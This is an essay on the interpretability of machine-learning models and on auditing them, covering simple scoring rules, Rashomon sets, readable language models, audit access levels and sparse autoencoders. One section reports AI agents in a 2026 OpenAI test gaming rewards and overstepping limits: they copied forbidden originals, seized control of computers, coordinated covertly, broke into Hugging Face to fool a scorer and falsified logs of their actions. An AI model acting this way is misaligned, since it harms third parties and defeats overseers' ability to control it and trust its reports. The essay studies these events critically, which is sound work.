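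The list looks like something a probation officer made up, but CORELS chose it by minimising

(share of past cases predicted wrongly) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, a rule is added only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most lists without checking them, and it found the best one in under a minute. According to Rudin, that list is as accurate as COMPAS and makes similar errors in both directions. This is consistent with Dressel and Farid's result using two facts.

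A point score avoids some of the sudden jumps. One that Rudin reproduces gives a prisoner a point for at least two previous arrests, another for at least five, another for any arrest under a local ordinance, and another for being 18 to 24 on release. It takes a point away from anyone aged 40 or over. The risk of arrest within three years is then

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old man with three previous arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, which gives a risk of 73 per cent. At 25, he would score 1 and the risk would be 50 per cent.

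### Why many good models make a simple one likely

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned it into a definition. Let F be all the models under consideration, L(f) the average error of a model f on the training data, and f* the model with the smallest error. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

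R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the bank's best model misclassifies 20 per cent of past loans and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 21 per cent.

A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. To see why, we can think of models as points that are close together if they make similar predictions. Suppose that every model in F is within some distance r of a simple one, and that the Rashomon set contains some model along with all the models within r of it. Then the simple model near that one is also in the Rashomon set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best model.

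Either assumption can fail. The set may be too small to contain such a ball, or the simple models may be too crude to come near the complex ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the set is probably large if several different kinds of algorithm perform alike. Finding the simple model may still take a hard search. But in all 52 public datasets that Semenova and her colleagues examined, allowing larger decision trees or more elaborate formulas reduced the error at first and then made little further difference.

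*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces the Rashomon effect to noise in the world. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on illnesses and job losses that aren't in his file, so an elaborate model can find little that a simple one misses. This suggests that simple models may fall short where there is little noise. A clear image of a handwritten digit, for example, leaves hardly any doubt about the answer, so noise can't explain a crude model's mistakes.

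Under the Rashomon effect, models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about individuals, so one may refuse a loan applicant whom another would accept. Rudin welcomes this variety because it lets experts pick a model they can understand. But it also means that the bank decides such an applicant's case by choosing a model, since the data don't determine the answer. This is better evidence that inscrutability is a product of power structures than most of what Kroll offers.

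### The FICO challenge and later comparisons

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, together with Google and several universities, held a competition on explaining black boxes. FICO supplied the credit histories of thousands of anonymous people with home-equity credit lines. Entrants had to train a complex model that predicted default and then explain it. Within about a week, a Duke University team that included Rudin found that neural networks and classical linear methods differed by less than 1 per cent in accuracy, so it ignored the instructions and submitted a readable model.

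*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes that entry. The model splits the 23 facts about each borrower among several small models and combines their results, so that a customer can examine each part separately. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports the team's later tests, in which the model classified 73.8 per cent of borrowers correctly, compared with about half for guessing. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, it ranked the defaulter as riskier about 81 per cent of the time. None of the other methods did significantly better.

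The Duke team did not win the main prize, but FICO gave it a separate award. FICO announced that the winners had shown that complex algorithms can be explainable, although the Duke entry had avoided using a complex algorithm. The company has also written that highly predictive credit models need not be black boxes. This is good evidence about loans, because it comes partly from a firm with an interest in the opposite conclusion. But FICO had already reduced each credit history to 23 meaningful facts before the teams saw the data, and that step is much of the work of making a model readable.

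A model that an expert can read may still confuse the people who have to use it. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested this in two areas of public policy. They asked participants to predict a model's output, name its most important input and say how well they felt they understood it. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin, but participants did not understand the interpretable models any better than the black boxes, possibly because extra information about a model confused them. The result weakens the idea that publishing a simple model is enough to end opacity for a lay person. It matters less to a defendant's lawyer, who can hire someone to read the rules but needs the published rules to be the ones the court used.

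More recent comparisons suggest that how much performance is lost by using a simple model varies considerably between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compared readable and black-box models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. On five of them, either a decision tree or a weighted sum came within 0.05 of the best black box. On another, the better of the two fell short by about 0.10, and on the last, the tree scored 0.448 against 0.638 for the black box. A bank with data like the last would get much worse predictions if it insisted on the tree. A tree with hundreds of branches is also too large for a person to follow in practice.

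*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. The same methods tended to perform best when the task was to predict a quantity. When the task was to sort cases into two groups, as in deciding whether to lend, the ranking wasn't stable, and a dataset's characteristics did little to predict which method would suit it. A bank therefore can't conclude from one interpretable method's failure that its problem needs a black box. It has to try several, and those that search for very compact models take much longer to train.

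Some developers instead attach a readable last step to a complex model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a system that predicts each outcome from a weighted average of earlier cases and shows the weights. On 55 datasets, its versions averaged 82.8 to 82.9 per cent accuracy, within 0.12 percentage points of a similar model without the readable step. An applicant refused a loan could learn which past borrowers counted most against him. But a neural network computes which borrowers resemble him by comparing lists of 512 numbers, and he could not learn why it matched him with them.

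There is also a theoretical argument against simple models. Agarwal, in *Trade-offs between fairness and interpretability*, proves within a formal framework that any simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. The intuition is that simple rules lump unlike people together, as when the bank's debt limit treats a man with large savings like a man with none. But the proof doesn't show how large the improvement is, or whether anyone could find it with the data a bank has.

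### Pictures, speech and language

Rudin's argument is weakest when the inputs mean nothing on their own. A handwritten 8 shifted two pixels to the left is still an 8, but most of the brightness values near its edges have changed, so no short list of rules about single pixels could recognize it reliably. Recorded speech has the same problem, since a sound wave is thousands of numbers a second. In written language each word has a meaning, but a model that only adds up words, like Burrell's spam filter, can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". No model that a person could work through by hand performs nearly as well as a neural network on these tasks.

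Many networks with quite different weights may recognise digits equally well, so the Rashomon set can be large here too. But the other supposition fails, because no simple model lies near any of these networks. This is the best case so far for the necessity claim, since the task itself seems to require a complex model, whoever owns the software.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that a short list of pixels would make no sense as an explanation. She recommends networks whose reasoning people can follow. One that her group helped to build identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or throat, with parts of training pictures and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A viewer can see that the network matched the bird's throat to one in a training picture, but not whether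 the match was based on the colour, the texture or the leaves behind the bird, because the lower layers that calculate the similarity are as hard to read as those in an ordinary network.

### Language models built to be read

In November 2025 OpenAI published an attempt to make the whole calculation readable in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. In an ordinary transformer, as in the bank's network, each unit takes input from many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. After every training step they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in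 a thousand remained nonzero.

They then gave the models twenty simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. The circuits were roughly sixteen times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

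One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close one bracket where it needed two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had predicted a mistake in a case nobody had tried, which Strandburg said people could do with a written rule but not with an unreadable model.

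Making the models sparser made them worse at predicting code, though enlarging them recovered some of the loss. To match ordinary models' ability, they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. They also concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, the necessity claim is true of those models. For a network with 1,101 weights, even a thousandfold increase in computing would cost the bank almost nothing, so it could at least try this method.

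Later work has added evidence that the sparse models are readable, but has not made them much larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes scaling these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge, and training them as much more expensive than training ordinary models.

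In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe labelling a huge body of text with more than 33,000 named concepts and training the model to pass its calculation through these concepts just before it produces a word. A further channel carries whatever the named concepts miss. A user can see how much each concept contributed to a word, and can turn a concept up or down to change the output. The company reports average test results within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. It also reports that the performance lost by making the models readable did not grow with model size.

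These are the developer's own measurements. A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raised the worry that training a model to display the right concepts could make it look interpretable while something else drives its decisions. The design partly addresses this because the concepts feed directly into the output, but an ordinary transformer still determines which concepts are present. If the bank used such a model to read loan applications, a clerk might learn that "financial distress" had counted against a man, but not what in his letter had activated that concept or whether the label matched what the model had detected. Steerling-8B can also trace a word in its output back to parts of the input, which helps but doesn't show how the model calculated the result.

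### What a controller gains from complexity

A controller may prefer a complex model because it is more accurate. For images and language, this is a good reason that has nothing to do with power. For structured data, the gain is often small, and the controller should have to show it.

Rudin admits that interpretable models can take more computing and expert effort, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build one. Those difficulties are real, but the controller decides whether the effort is worthwhile, while other people bear most of the harm from a bad model. She points out that a prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a complicated risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

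The last reason is that secrecy is profitable, and this one is entirely about power. A company can charge for every COMPAS score, but nobody would pay a licence fee for three short rules. The Duke team itself doubted that FICO would want to release a fully readable credit model. Companies also say that secrecy stops people from cheating. Rudin replies that a good credit score should improve only when a person becomes a better credit risk, so a score that applicants can easily manipulate measures the wrong things. Her argument is persuasive for debts and missed payments, but less so for fraud detection, where the people under suspicion are trying to look honest.

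She proposes that the law should forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Somebody would have to decide what counts as equal, and a vendor who controls the data could build the simple model half-heartedly and report that it failed. She also makes a milder proposal, which would require anyone who introduces a black box to publish the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, so that critics can challenge a poor attempt. The judges in Eric Loomis's case would then have known how much accuracy, if any, the secret formula added.

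## From 2020: general-purpose models, and how far purpose and behaviour explain them

Rudin's comparisons of simple and complex models need a fixed task, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Since 2020 the most widely discussed trained models have had no such task. A company trains a *general-purpose model* on an enormous collection of text, and its customers then decide whether to use it to write software, translate contracts or summarise medical notes. A bank might use one to read the letters that applicants enclose with their loan forms, although the company did not train it with loans in mind.

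General-purpose models are harder to understand in both of the ways Kroll thought people could understand software. It is harder to understand a model through its purpose and design when customers decide its purposes later, and through its measured results when the input can be any text. Two controllers, the developer and a customer such as a bank, also share the job of judging whether the system is fit for use. The developer doesn't know what the bank will use the model for, and the bank saw nothing of the training.

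### Why a training objective is not a specification

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, it receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

loss = −log(probability assigned to the token that actually came next)

The loss falls as the model puts more probability on what people wrote. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69.

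Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" appear many times in the training text. In 70 per cent of cases the writer continued with "Canberra", and in 30 per cent, wrongly, with "Sydney". If the model assigns Canberra the probability q and Sydney the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. A model that meets the objective perfectly therefore gives the wrong city a probability of 30 per cent. A specification for a reference book would require Canberra every time. The objective also doesn't specify what the model should do when someone asks it for medical advice or tries to trick it.

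Developers then add reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score, the *reward*, is closer to what the developers want, but it measures only what the scorer can detect.

In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described an *agent*, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions such as running programs. It had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, although it could compare its results with the original's. It found a way to reach the original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so training made such behaviour more likely. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of more of the computer than anyone had intended, changed the time,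 and also earned a reward.

Both agents met the objective while defeating the purpose of the task. As with the loan network, there was no specification to check the weights against, and writing one would be difficult. OpenAI points out that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide during training which shortcuts should count as cheating.

### Abilities that developers found afterwards

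Developers can't list a general-purpose model's abilities before they test it, so its purpose doesn't explain what it can do. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Its training objective was to predict the next token, not to do arithmetic, but after a few worked examples it got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion weights, trained in the same way, got fewer than 10 per cent right.

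People discovered some abilities only after a model was on sale. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that one of OpenAI's later models solved 17.7 per cent of the arithmetic problems in a standard test. When they added the words "Let's think step by step", the same model, with the same weights, solved 78.7 per cent. A customer who had tested it without those words would have badly underestimated it.

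Sudden improvements can partly result from how researchers score a model's answers, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each digit right with probability p. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. If p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as models grow, the share of correct answers jumps from 3 to 59 per cent. Someone who had counted correct digits could have predicted this improvement.

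This supports Kroll's argument, because it explains some surprises as failures to measure the right thing. It explains Kojima's result less well. A developer can only track an ability that somebody has thought of, and measuring the model's answers to the plain questions would not have revealed how adding five words could change them.

### Behaviour specifications and system cards

Developers have partly filled the gap between objective and specification by writing down how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks the company's rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on the model, then those of users. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models that gives reasons as well as rules.

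A reader can use such a document to judge that a particular answer was a mistake. But people have to interpret it, and two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer was helpful or evasive. An engineer also cannot point to the weights that carry out a given rule. She can train the model to follow the document and count how often the model departs from it, so the document's value as an explanation depends largely on this testing.

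Developers report many of those tests in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a model's release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, covers the model's skills, its responses to harmful requests, its conduct when it uses tools, and signs that it might deceive its users. It also records how the company decided that the model had not reached certain levels of danger, one of which concerned the ability to do AI research without people. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer rule out this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees. None thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools.

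That is the kind of judgement of fitness Kroll asks for, with reasons that an outsider can dispute. One might well object that sixteen company employees are too few and have too much stake in the result. The card leaves out the number of weights and describes the training data only in broad categories. Such omissions are a choice, as OpenAI showed in 2023 when it openly withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and data from the model's technical report, citing competition as well as safety.

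Even from a complete card, the bank could not learn whether the model marks down applicants who write poor English, because the developer didn't know that anyone would use it to judge applicants. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) attributes the opacity of large models both to their complexity and to companies and governments that find it useful. Tran also makes the comparison with medicines that Lazar resists, on the grounds that regulators approve drugs without a full account of how they work. The comparison is helpful, but a drug trial covers a stated illness and dose. A general-purpose model needs a new trial for each serious use, and here only the bank is in a position to run one.

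### The arithmetic of testing

A system with only thirty yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible cases, and testing one every second would take 34 years. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

Testers therefore take a sample. If the system fails on a share f of its uses, the chance that n independent random tests all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 tests and sees no failure. To find the highest failure rate that she can't reasonably exclude, she sets this chance at 5 per cent:

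(1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1 per cent

She can now say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails at most about once in a thousand uses, or 1,000 times in a million. That may be good enough for a program that suggests recipes, but not for one that sets radiation doses.

Rare triggers are harder still. If a failure occurs only under a condition that arises once in a billion uses, the chance of meeting that condition in a million random tests is

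1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1 per cent

A tester would need about three billion tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one of every billion requests. A popular model may handle three billion requests from the public, who are then testing it without having agreed to.

These figures are valid only if the tests are a random sample of real uses. Nobody knows all the uses a general-purpose model will have next year, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

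People can learn much more from a few tests if they know something about the system's design. If the regulator knows that the bank's program refuses everybody above some debt limit, she can invent an applicant who is acceptable in all other respects and try a debt of 50 per cent of income. If the program accepts him, she tries 75 per cent, and if it refuses him, she tries 25. Seven such tests locate the limit to within one percentage point. Without that knowledge, she would learn only how the program treats those seven applicants. So measured behaviour can't simply replace knowledge of the design where the design is unreadable.

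### What auditors need to see

In 2024 the usual outside audit of a leading model consisted of sending it questions and reading the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this was too little. They point out that a finite number of questions can never guarantee anything about a system unless the auditor adds assumptions about how it works. They distinguish several kinds of access, which the bank's loan network can illustrate:

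| Access | What the auditor gets | With the loan network |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of her choice | She submits invented applicants and sees their scores |
| Grey-box | Some internal quantities as well | She also sees what some of the fifty units pass on |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy it | She sends the bank a program, which it runs on the network |
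| White-box | The weights and internal activity, with the ability to retrain the model | She takes the whole file and experiments with it |
| Outside-the-box | Records of how people built, tested and used the model | She reads the past loans, the staff's test results and their reasons |

One advantage of white-box access is speed. An auditor searching for an applicant to whom the network gives an absurd score needs to know, at each step, which small change in the facts moves the score most. With the weights, she can calculate the effect of all twenty facts at once. Without them, she has to submit the applicant once unchanged and once more with each fact changed, which takes 21 queries per step. For an image with a million brightness values, each step would take a million and one queries.

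An auditor can also retrain the model a little. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small number of new examples can undo most of that training. Retraining lets the auditor learn what the model could do if someone stole it, which she couldn't learn from its refusals. Casper and colleagues add that an auditor can't tell from questions alone whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. And a developer who knows the questions in advance can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

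Outside-the-box access is closest to what Kroll wanted, since it covers the developer's methods, data and internal findings. It also helps an auditor choose what to test. For example, if she learns that the people who rated the model's answers during training all came from one country, she knows which biases to test for first.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* argues for auditing systems through questions and answers because the results are faithful to how a system behaves in practice, the method works on any kind of model, and it creates fewer risks than stronger access. The paper calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. This does not really conflict with Casper and colleagues, who never suggest that auditors should stop asking questions.

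Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues say auditors could work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already do. They also note that Google, while lobbying over the European Union's AI law in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code. They found no support for this claim. If a company only lets auditors put questions to its model and read the answers, and then argues that nobody can understand the model, it is partly responsible for that lack of understanding.

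But full access would not remove all the opacity. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to thoroughly analyse a large model's computation.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

An incident in July 2026 showed how little a developer may know about its own models while testing them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software, to find out what protection its models needed before release. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities, and it intended the agents to work in isolation from the internet and from one another.

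Instead, agents found a way to exchange messages and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers. Most of the agents used an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

OpenAI's chronology shows how late it understood this. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, agents brought down an internal service, and staff found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it. They made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents did not understand at the time what the message board meant.

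The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, after another alert. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the company's monitoring had been inadequate. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a statement that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted.

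### What the investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report appeared in August as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

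They could also explain much of why it happened, because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked and OpenAI had kept it. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But their reasoning shows that they assumed the automatic scorer would check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

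OpenAI's report gives a different motive, describing the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Both reports appeared on the same day and rest on the same company's records. The intrusion fits either motive, so knowing what the agents did was not enough to establish why they did it. Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence, because they traced the agents' reasoning message by message, but their disagreement with OpenAI shows that even a full record needs interpretation.

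The reconstruction required unusual access. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board, which broke down into the 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. This was more than three people could read, so they used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating, analyse it. They report that it made mistakes that took them some time to notice, that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was describing, and that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

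In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The investigators found only small and obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they might have missed subtler falsification. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its own monitors see.

The investigators had what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access to the most important model, but not black-box access. They could read what it had written but not ask it anything new, because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. So nobody could run the obvious experiment of giving the same agents only solvable tasks to see whether they still joined in.

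OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. The agreed questions left out the company's safeguards, its response and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment beyond the credits. They admit they were aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* thought that OpenAI had taken credit for independence while setting very restrictive terms, and wanted the law to compel access after serious incidents. That seems a fair criticism of the arrangement, even if it produced far more information than the public usually gets.

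### Unforeseen complexity or poor oversight

People drew opposite lessons from the attack. In WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools rejected the idea that the AI had acted on its own. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, and he thought talk of rogue AI took pressure off the company. Other experts in the article were more struck by how cleverly the models had caused trouble without human direction.

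Much of the evidence supports Cools. OpenAI chose to test without safeguards, to give agents far more time to reason than its customers get, and to resume after an attack on its own systems. It estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In its preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its commercial products cut the tendency to attack other systems by a factor of about a hundred. The design also explains part of what happened. CyberScoop reported, based on the technical report, that OpenAI had trained the experimental model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and the agents then showed both. Kroll recommends this kind of explanation, and it works better here than one might expect for a system with no fixed purpose.

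He goes too far in saying that the system simply followed its instructions. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company, and in their written reasoning many agents recognised that this was outside their task. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report didn't include the exact instructions, which would have let outsiders check this. The surprise wasn't limited to OpenAI. One of the investigators followed the official report with a personal essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Axios reported that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during tests. Careless supervision at one company can't explain all of these incidents, although three companies can make similar mistakes under similar pressure.

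The two readings are answers to different questions. The power claim explains well why OpenAI failed to notice for a week. The company owned every record, the agents' reasoning was mostly in readable English, and staff had seen the message board two months earlier. Nobody had to understand the models' weights to know that something was wrong. The amount of material was a real obstacle, much as Wiener had feared when he wrote that understanding may come only after a fast machine has finished. But OpenAI decided how many agents to run and how closely to watch them.

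OpenAI's position gave it much less of an advantage in explaining why training produced agents that behaved like this. Only afterwards, by searching millions of old records, did it find that the more serious kind of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the experimental model. It believes the habit spread from training with an official collaboration tool, where working together earned rewards. That is a plausible hypothesis, but nobody has confirmed it by examining the model's weights. In its September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explained that it had first treated the attack as a security problem and later came to see it as the result of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

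METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would remove the cause. METR accepts that a full enquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To test OpenAI's hypothesis, somebody would have to train a comparable model without the collaboration tool, or find what in the existing model makes an agent look for other agents.

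## From 2020: what researchers can read inside a trained network

*Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to identify the computations a trained network performs internally, such as the ones that made OpenAI's agents look for one another. It is the most direct test of the claim that some inscrutability comes from complexity alone. Researchers at a company like Anthropic have the code, the weights and the skill, and their employer pays them to understand its models, so if they can't explain an answer, it isn't because someone is hiding the explanation from them.

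In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outsiders are right to be alarmed when they learn that developers don't understand their own models. He compared training to growing a plant, where the gardener controls the conditions but not the exact shape. He also called this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That claim overlooks the programs Weizenbaum complained about in the 1970s, although the programmers who wrote those had once understood the parts.

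Pasquale would probably distrust Amodei's admission of ignorance, but Amodei also described how that ignorance limits companies' use of the models. Lenders, for example, can't use them for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model through interpretability by 2027, though he thought a dependable "brain scan" of the most advanced models might take five to ten years. He opposed legally requiring companies to perform such scans, arguing that nobody yet knew what the law should specify.

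When he wrote, Anthropic had just published a method for tracing parts of a model's computation. In July 2026 the company added a method for listing some of the concepts a model is working with at a given moment. Both methods leave most of a large model unexplained.

### Why a single unit has no single meaning

Early work on image-recognition networks was encouraging. Amodei describes a unit that responded to cars by combining signals from other units that responded to wheels. In language models, researchers found a few units like this, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

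The usual explanation is *superposition*. A model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over several units and uses each unit for several concepts. Suppose a model that reads loan applicants' letters has only two units for three concepts, and that a unit's value may be negative. It could represent each concept by a different pair of values:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
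|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 0 |
| Illness | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Divorce | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A letter that mentions only debt sets the units to (1, 0). To check for a concept, a later part of the model multiplies each value by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the results. For debt this gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and for illness and divorce it gives −0.5. If the later part ignores negative results, it detects only debt, which is how the model fits three concepts into two units.

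This stops working when too many concepts occur together. A letter about illness and divorce sets the units to (−1, 0), and each concept then registers at only half strength. A letter about all three sets them to (0, 0), the same as a letter about none. But most passages mention very few of the concepts a model represents, so this rarely happens, and a model that represents more concepts in this way predicts text better.

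A person who looks only at unit 1 sees it go up for debt and down for illness and divorce, a pattern that no word describes. Burrell found the same difficulty in her digit network. Superposition is one explanation that doesn't depend on who owns the model.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates the concepts

If the concepts are mixed together, researchers can try to unmix them. The main tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes the first network's activity as a sum of *features*, with only a few features active at a time:

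activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern of unit values, like a row of the table, and each f is the strength of that pattern, which can't be negative. There are many more patterns than units. Nobody supplies the patterns. Training finds them by reducing

(error of the description)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

over a great many examples. The second term penalises descriptions that use more than they need.

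The loan letters show why the penalty is necessary. When the units' values are (1, 0), debt at strength 1 describes them perfectly. But the three patterns in the table add up to zero, so debt at 1.5 with illness and divorce at 0.5 each also describes them perfectly. The strengths total 1 in the first description and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty selects the first, which is correct.

The penalty also biases strengths downward. With λ at 0.1, the strength f of debt that minimises (1 − f)² + 0.1f is 0.95 instead of 1. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes a version, designed at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, that reduces this bias.

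Features come without names, so researchers read the passages in which a feature is active and label it, or have another model do so. Amodei mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can test a label by changing the feature's strength. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model produced text about the bridge in unrelated conversations.

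Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the company had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

The features may not be basic units either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) applied a second autoencoder to the features of the first, and a feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The number of features a researcher allows therefore affects which concepts she finds. This means there may be no single correct list of a model's concepts to disclose, though the features can still be accurate, as maps of one place can be at different scales.

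### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

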